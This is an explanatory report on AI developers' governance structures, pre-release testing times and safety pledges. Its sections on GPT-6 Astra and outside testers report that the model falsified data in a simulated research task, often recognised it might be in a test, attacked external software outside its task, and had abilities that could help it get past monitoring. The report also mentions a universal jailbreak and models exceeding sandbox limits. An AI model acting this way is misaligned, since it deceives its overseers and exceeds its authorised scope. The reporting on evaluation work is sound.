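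Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, which excludes most of the people an accident would harm. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At the offer price, bringing such a case at Anthropic would have required roughly $22 billion of stock before the listing, and about 24,000 shares, worth $2 million, afterwards. Going public therefore made the duty easier to enforce, although a shareholder with $2 million at stake is more likely to complain about too much caution than too little.

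xAI shows how quietly a company can give up the status. Musk's company registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, from state records, that it had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was attacking OpenAI for abandoning its mission. One of Musk's lawyers was still describing xAI as a benefit corporation in court papers a year later. So the reports are right, and xAI had made the change long before SpaceX acquired it in 2026. No public fight preceded it, because a benefit corporation needs the consent of its shareholders, not of the public it promises to benefit.

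### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because they wanted people with no financial stake in the company to choose most of its directors. The trustees started with one of five board seats. They would gain the right to elect a majority over time, according to the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

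Anthropic's trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Amodei. A spokesperson confirmed this after OpenAI's crisis, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The trustees would have to choose directors who then decided to dismiss him, so they couldn't remove him suddenly. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic about the design, still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen there.

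Critics had the opposite worry, that the trust had too little power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported that before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust. Trustees who know this have a reason to avoid quarrels with investors, even without a threat.

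The trust has chosen directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but has never publicly removed one or opposed a release. Its four current members are the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. These trustees may judge people and institutions well, but they would depend heavily on others to tell them whether a disputed test result was alarming.

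### Who can overrule whom after the listing

The founders' 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters comes from a single Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the listing in November 2026. The share pays nothing, and issuing new stock can't dilute it. Founder LLC holds it, and each founder has one vote on how to use it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes that any four of the seven founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split the way the public's do.

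Through a special Class T share, the trust formally elects four of the seven directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates the fourth of these directors, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent to the appointment or removal. Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. Most listed companies must fill such a committee with independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because of the trust's power over the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

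| Decision | Who decides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the seven directors | The trust | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
| Three more directors | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC | The public can't outvote the founders |
| The seventh director | The trust nominates | A committee expected to be under founder control must consent |
| General shareholder votes | Any four founders | If the founders are deadlocked, the public's votes generally decide |
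| Dismissing the chief executive | The board | The trust can act only through the directors it chooses |

Neither side can fill a majority of the board alone. If the trust wanted a new chief executive and the founders didn't, its three directors would need one more vote, either from the seventh director or from someone the founders had helped elect. If the seventh director sided with the founders, the trust could not replace that person without the committee's consent. The founders would also need the seventh director's vote to override the trust's three directors on a release. Two sides with reason to disagree about risk might therefore have to agree on who casts the deciding vote, which could be a safeguard. In practice, though, a candidate both sides accept is unlikely to stop a launch readily.

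Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how Anthropic is governed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold another special class of share, which votes only on certain limited matters. The trustees, who had to worry about outside investors before the listing, now have more reason to worry about the people who build the models and own stock in the company.

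The founders also have a lot of money at stake. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens the personal motive to rush, though a founder may also want the charities to receive as much as possible.

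This balance will shift as the founders leave. Class F starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. After another 450 days, the company takes the share back without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, and public shareholders would fill the other seats. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace it all at once. For now, "the founders are accountable to themselves," says Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds.

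### Two readings of the record

On a pessimistic reading, these structures last only until they meet objections from someone who can take away the money or the staff. OpenAI's 2023 crisis supports this most directly, because the directors used a power that nobody disputed and most of them lost their seats within five days. DeepMind's failure supports it too, although Google already owned the company and only had to refuse. xAI's case is weaker evidence of commercial pressure, since Musk controlled the company and nobody has shown that an investor demanded the change.

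Others think a company's structure has a small effect on its decisions. Their best example is OpenAI, whose leaders had announced that its non-profit would give up control. In May 2025, after talks with two public officials, they announced that the non-profit would keep control, and investors continued to fund the company. But this worked because the non-profit's legal status as a charity let outsiders intervene. A company founded without a charity, like Anthropic, has no equivalent official to answer to.

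Anthropic's listing also shows that investors will accept very little power when they badly want the shares. They paid $81.3 billion for stock that can't outvote the founders. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, in The Straits Times, quotes a warning in a draft prospectus that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests. Paul Abrahimzadeh, a technology investor quoted in an article that The Irish Times reprinted from The New York Times, said, "You have to own it. The question is at what price?" Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, said that investment managers who called him before the sale seldom asked about governance.

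Anthropic's leaders can therefore delay a model without fearing that shareholders will vote them out. The share structure doesn't protect them from losing customers, having to pay for chips or falling behind rivals. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised not to bend to business pressure, which included pacing training and release and "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe. If the founders kept that promise even when it lost the company money, their 50.1% would protect the decision from impatient investors. If they broke it, the trust's three directors would need a fourth vote to stop them, and any attempt to replace the founders would depend on whether the staff stayed.

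## What happened to testing when a release was due?

Even founders who can't lose a shareholder vote have to decide how long to test a finished model, and they rarely publish what they decide. Outsiders rely on company documents, journalists with sources inside the companies, and the organisations that developers invite to test their models. The record starts in 2019, when a developer lost very little by holding back a language model.

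### Restraint before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage for several paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news, so at first it released only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied how believable readers found the model's writing and how extremists might adapt it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

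Some researchers dismissed the staged release as publicity. It also kept the full model's abilities from the public for less than nine months, because in August two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. OpenAI had no product or waiting customers in 2019, so the delay is weak evidence of how it would behave under commercial pressure.

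Google was cautious for longer and had more at stake. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but offered no public demonstration, citing safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly refused requests from the two engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, to let the public use it. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. In 2022 Google let a small number of people try Meena's successor, LaMDA, through a restricted app.

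Google's caution also suited its business. Chatbots invent facts, and a search engine that does so may lose its users' trust. According to CNBC, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the "reputational risk". Anthropic had no such business to protect when it chose not to release the first Claude that year, so its restraint is harder to explain by self-interest.

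### The Gebru dispute

Google was less tolerant of research into the technology's harms. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington. They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from unchecked text, and write so fluently that readers credit them with understanding. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

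Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied in December that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says it fired her. Dean wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review one day before the deadline instead of two weeks before, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Her colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice, and that its reviewers normally looked for confidential material, not missing citations. The academic conference accepted the paper.

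Outsiders can't tell whether the missed deadline was the real reason. But Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to portray its technology negatively. Google already used a large language model in its search engine, and even a company with no competitors would dislike a paper criticising its product. Rivalry between developers therefore doesn't explain this episode well, and a common rule on testing times would not have prevented it.

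### What ChatGPT changed

OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". According to The New York Times, executives had told staff about two weeks earlier to get it ready because they worried that a rival would release a chatbot first. The Atlantic reported that the executives had heard Anthropic was working on one. If so, Claude helped start the race even though Anthropic kept it private. In OpenAI's defence, customers had been using closely related models for months, so the rushed release exposed the public to less new technology than it might seem.

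Google's management declared a "code red" within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned more than 20 AI products, proposed a "green lane" to speed up its ethics reviews, and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. This is some of the best evidence in the record because it comes from a company document and shows a developer changing its standard within weeks of a competitor's release, although the known faults of chatbots had not changed.

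Google released its chatbot, Bard, that March. Bloomberg reported in April that employees who tried it beforehand had called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to launch. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the group reviewing new AI products, had overruled reviewers who judged that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided on a limited, experimental launch.

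Microsoft added a chatbot using GPT-4 to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The chatbot soon insulted and threatened users, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. It said that very long chats could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people using a search tool for companionship.

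Microsoft had some warning. In November 2022 a user in India complained on its public support forum about a rude chatbot that called itself Sydney, as Bing's chatbot later did. In 2024 Microsoft admitted, after first denying it, that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in small trials in India. The safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed those trials beforehand.

Microsoft was hurrying before ChatGPT came out. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording from October 2022 in which a Microsoft vice-president told the company's ethics and society team that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers was "very, very high". Microsoft had just cut the team from about 30 people to seven, and closed it the following March. The company replied that it had more people than before working on responsible AI in its product teams and in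 a central office. Microsoft saw a chance to take customers from Google's search engine even before ChatGPT gave Google a reason to move faster.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it under its own name in March 2023. Bing's users had been talking to GPT-4 for five weeks by then, so they got it before the six months were over. More than 50 outside experts looked for faults in the model. The team that later became METR tested whether earlier versions could act on their own, but had no access to the final one.

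OpenAI also asked forecasters how launching GPT-4 might affect the race between AI developers, and published the results in the model's system card. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the pressure on other developers to speed up. OpenAI launched it with a livestreamed demonstration. Still, its assessment of GPT-4 was long and well documented for 2023.

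OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week and had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said the week had been enough to finish the tests, but that the company had since decided not to work that way again.

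The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to announce GPT-4o before Google's conference. If that is right, OpenAI set the length of a safety test to fit a rival's schedule, which is very close to what the claim about competition predicts. It is less clear that the extra weeks would have changed the outcome, since OpenAI eventually rated the model's risks low or medium.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. OpenAI presents it as an account of safety work done before the release, but outside testers worked from early March until late June, so some of their testing took place after the launch. This is partly because GPT-4o could also speak, and OpenAI held back most of that function until the summer. Customers had used the text version for almost three months before they could read how OpenAI had assessed it.

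### Days, and documents that came late

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed the story. Some testers had less than a week with new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM quotes a current tester who called this "reckless" and thought more powerful models needed more caution. The model awaiting release was o3, which spends longer reasoning before it answers.

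According to the Financial Times, a tester of GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them, unless newer methods can find such abilities faster. OpenAI said its methods were faster because it had automated many tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When OpenAI released o3 a few days later, METR wrote publicly that it had tested the model in a relatively short time.

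Other developers also published their documents late, or not at all, that spring and summer. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, when anyone could already use the model for free. Google said that it had tested the model internally and that the model was still experimental. Critics found the first card too short to be useful, and Google published a fuller one later that month. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier.

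xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without any account of its safety tests. A day earlier, its predecessor had been posting antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI owned. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the missing documentation in public. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had evaluated the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

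Google and xAI may have finished their tests before launch and written the model cards afterwards. But when a developer publishes its results only after launch, outsiders can't object beforehand, and the developer has one less incentive to fix an embarrassing result before customers use the model.

### Working conditions for outside testers

By July 2026, short testing windows had become a common complaint. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some outside evaluators said they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited how many requests they could send, so a team could use up its requests before its time ran out.

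Good tests have also become expensive, since models now get nearly full marks on many older hacking benchmarks. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

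Developers give outside evaluators access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, who thinks the short testing windows and limited access follow from this dependence. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may not receive the next model, and that risk can affect what evaluators write even if no developer threatens them.

Testers may give up some control over what they publish in return for access, as METR did with OpenAI. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report, and that this was not true of any other report on its site. METR (2026) attached the same notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. For that evaluation, OpenAI provided the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards, which ordinary customers can't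 get. METR says the approval was required because it had received sensitive information. A developer can reasonably check a report for secrets, but lawyers can do that, and it is harder to see why the communications team also needs to approve it.

Even a government body may not get to test the finished product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI could not verify the final version itself.

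Outside testing can itself be dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond their intended limits at AISI and at Irregular, a company that tests hacking ability. At Irregular, a faulty set-up had connected supposedly isolated models to the public internet. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI would review its procedures for outside tests and concentrate on higher-risk evaluations. That response is reasonable, but it also gives developers a good reason to admit fewer testers.

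Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for testing models earlier. He says a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before public release comes too late. Earlier testing would also ease some of the pressure in the last few days before a launch. Developers would still need to check the final model, because it can differ from the versions tested during training.

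### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, the day of the release. It is far more detailed than the 2025 cards and includes short reports from several outside testers, including what they could not establish.

The outside testers could say most about Astra's skills. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges that Irregular set it in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that one successful attack on a browser was made with part of the browser's protection switched off, so an attacker would have needed a further step in ordinary use. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for the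 previous model.

OpenAI's own findings on hacking were more alarming than Irregular's. Its experts gave Astra source code and ordinary tools but no hints, and after 29 hours the model had broken into a browser. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra try again on the official release. It succeeded in another 12 hours. OpenAI relied on work like this to place Astra at its Critical level. If it had wanted only to reassure its customers, it could have stopped at Irregular's results.

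Testing how a model tends to behave was harder. Apollo had three days, including two with fast access to a near-final version of Astra whose reasoning it could read. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of runs, and in 50.6% when it was set to reason for as long as possible. Apollo concluded that, because these mentions were so frequent and the testing time so short, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

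Fast access mattered here as much as the number of days. If Apollo had run the task only 100 times, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing Astra falsify anything. A 95% chance would have taken around 1,760 runs. A tester who shares a slow connection with others could easily complete too few runs to see any falsification, and honestly report finding none.

AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked external software projects that were not part of its task. When AISI told it more explicitly that the internet was off limits, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so AISI could not say whether it would do the same to real targets. AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help a model get past monitoring, but did not test whether Astra does so. AISI said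 its monitoring work was limited in depth because time was short. It was also unable to complete tests in which the model acts over many steps.

Twenty-five days after the launch, AISI reported that Astra carried out such attacks more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. On launch day, OpenAI had told customers that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both statements can be true because OpenAI used different tests from AISI's. The launch summary did not mention AISI's findings or Apollo's doubts, though OpenAI included them in the full card. On 9 September, OpenAI expanded the card's warnings to say that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra would be reliable elsewhere.

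Rodriguez (2026) says the testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. That goes further than the card. Apollo was describing what its own tests could show about the model's aims, AISI made no claim about how well monitoring works overall, and neither tester advised OpenAI in the card to hold Astra back. Rodriguez also says that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. Apollo found that rate only at the highest reasoning setting, and the rate was 9.6% when OpenAI simulated its employees' everyday coding requests. Still, OpenAI released the model knowing that at least one outside tester considered its own reassuring results nearly uninformative.

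### How far the record supports the complaint

The table gives reported test times for the best-documented releases. "Not disclosed" means the developer has not said how long it tested.

| Release | Time for tests | Source for the time | Safety document | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Nine months from announcement to full release | OpenAI | Reports during the delay | No strong evidence of misuse |
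| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI | At launch | Time needed for safety work |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for catastrophic dangers | Washington Post | 87 days later | A stressful launch, but no corners cut |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Not disclosed | None | 22 days later | The release was experimental |
| o3, April 2025 | Under a week for some testers | Financial Times | At launch | Automation saves time |
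| Grok 4, July 2025 | Not disclosed | None | 42 days later | An adviser said xAI had run tests |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Three days for Apollo | OpenAI | At launch, with caveats expanded six days later | Its own tests showed better alignment |

The fall from six months to three days is smaller than it looks, because the figures measure different things. OpenAI's whole safety programme for GPT-4 lasted six months, while the three days were one outside organisation's part of the work on Astra, which OpenAI had been testing for weeks. A like-for-like comparison would be between what outside testers got in 2023 and what they get now, but the evidence for that is mostly the testers' own accounts.

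The length of a testing period is also a poor measure of the effort put into it. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used about 200,000 hours of chip time, which a thousand chips could complete in just over eight days. No team of people could have made as many attempts in six months. But automated tests mostly look for faults that people have already thought of. However many chips a developer has, it still takes people weeks to notice a new kind of behaviour, devise a test for it and work out whether the result means anything. AISI did this kind of work when it built its new exercise around attacks that other models had recently made.

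The sources are biased in opposite directions. Staff who talk to reporters about a rushed launch are usually unhappy with it, while colleagues who thought a week was enough have no reason to contact one. Outside testers who hope to receive the next model have a reason to hold back criticism. The most reliable evidence is therefore what people admit against their own interest. For example, OpenAI's tester conceded that the GPT-4o schedule was a mistake, and OpenAI published Apollo's doubts in its system card.

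There is stronger evidence that developers moved quickly than there is about why. For ChatGPT, Bard and GPT-4o, there are reports of executives choosing a release date or relaxing a review because of a particular rival. There are no similar reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, and carelessness about documentation would explain their late documentation as well as pressure from a rival would.

Astra's launch is the hardest to explain as simply rushed. OpenAI had spent the summer slowing down, and it released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical. Apollo got three of those days for testing. OpenAI may have had good reasons, since it was restricting access to the model for security and a near-final version may have existed only towards the end. But it had been able to pause training for two weeks, so it could probably have given its outside testers a second week.

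## Did the developers keep the safety promises they made?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises to bring in outside evaluators for some models "when available and feasible". It sets no minimum testing time, so OpenAI did not break that promise by giving Apollo only three days to test Astra. Developers have made more specific promises about what they would spend on safety, when they would stop, and what they would do for governments.

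### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much more intelligent than people. The company announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, and that it hoped to solve it in that time.

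OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20%. OpenAI allocated chips every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between these reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes a breach hard to prove. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never said whether it meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The four years don't end until July 2027. OpenAI also pledged the computing power to the problem, not only to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. It could therefore count work done elsewhere in the company.

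The pledge also became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year, because it was fixed at a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year (an invented rate), the pledged amount would be 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

A plan to supply most of the computing power later doesn't explain the refusals, because the company could still have granted some early requests. The team had to give up its more ambitious ideas for lack of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. Nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. On either account, managers left the team short of chips despite the company's public pledge.

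Leike resigned in May 2024, the week OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and set out a plan that favored testing models under development over theoretical work on future ones. That approach to safety research is defensible, but it is quite different from the one OpenAI had announced ten months earlier.

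### The "Right to Warn" and later departures

OpenAI's staff had a financial reason not to complain in public. According to Kahn, people who left had to sign an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement contained this clause. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders, refused to sign, and has said that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

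After Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company soon released former employees from the clause. But the threat alone was enough to keep some of Kahn's sources anonymous, because they were afraid of losing their shares.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that confidentiality agreements silence the people who know most about the risks. Whistleblower laws offered them little help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

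The signatories asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Companies have most reason to resist this request, since an employee may misjudge what counts as a risk and publish a trade secret. The letter did not call for slower development, though a later employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, did.

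OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Anthropic has since adopted much of the first request. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage employees from raising safety concerns publicly. The company had admitted in 2024 that some of its severance agreements contained such terms. The California law SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

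Departures continued in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for AGI, left and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for it. OpenAI disbanded his team. Anthropic has lost critics too, including Jacob Coxon in September 2026. Departures are weak evidence by themselves, because well-known researchers get many job offers and a company can spread safety work across several teams. Leike's complaint deserves more weight because he named a specific shortage and several colleagues confirmed it.

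### Staff and chips in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both describing large shifts towards safety. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. In November it began moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. OpenAI instead gave a figure for computing resources, reporting that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power being monitored.

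This 20% is very different from the 20% in the Superalignment pledge. If, hypothetically, a tenth of OpenAI's computing power went to monitored work, the monitoring would use 2% of the total. Anthropic's figure of about 6% of research computing power, from one week in July, is more comparable to OpenAI's pledge, but it predates the November transfers. A headcount is hard to compare with either figure, because 100 people could be a tenth of a company's technical staff or a fiftieth.

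Anthropic's transfers are easier to believe than a four-year pledge because they had already happened or were under way. They would mean much less if most of the people transferred returned to capability work in January, when Anthropic plans to start training its next model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic wrote, as quoted by PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than the company could comply with the safety procedures. The promise applied whatever Anthropic's rivals did, except in an extreme emergency.

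Anthropic reported some small breaches itself. In October 2024, it acknowledged on its policy page that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal, which seems right. It also changed the deadline it had missed, requiring evaluations every six months instead of every three.

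Anthropic made a more troubling change in May 2025. It narrowed the security standard for its next safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. A safety promise doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can lower the requirement just before having to meet it. The old standard may still have been unrealistic, because protecting a model from its own engineers is extremely hard.

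In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with two narrower ones, in version 3.0 of the policy. Both concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Under one of them, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

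The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise requires a delay in a close race with even one careless competitor, and the race was at least close in the autumn of 2026.

The new version was only a partial retreat. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, but turned some demanding future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also has to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but if Anthropic goes ahead largely because rivals'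 models are already dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he prefers an open withdrawal to a silent one just before a release. The timing counts in Anthropic's favour, because it withdrew the promise before the promise required it to stop.

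Anthropic has kept amending the text. In April it stated explicitly that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It had said it would probably do so when it judged that Mythos Preview fell short of that threshold. By 8 July Anthropic had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

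### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower after safeguards were added. The April 2025 version rates the model's abilities first and judges the safeguards separately. Fortune (2025) contrasted the original limit with OpenAI's new willingness to consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions. The change was smaller than this contrast suggests, because under either version OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities once it thought the safeguards were good enough.

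The clause about rivals was a bigger change. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Under the full text, the clause also applies if a rival has developed such a system but not released it. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

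Rodriguez paraphrases OpenAI's rules as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," but presents this as a quotation and leaves out all the conditions. The conditions are real limits, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

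OpenAI also promised in 2025 that if a model reached the Critical level, it would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra became a test of this promise in August 2026, and OpenAI did not halt all work on it. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused, while some training and evaluation continued under its strictest security controls.

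OpenAI arguably kept this promise, and doing so was expensive. On a strict reading, it should have stopped all work on Astra while it was still settling those controls. But at that point it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. OpenAI did that and more. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, after weeks of strengthening its security, and released the model two days later.

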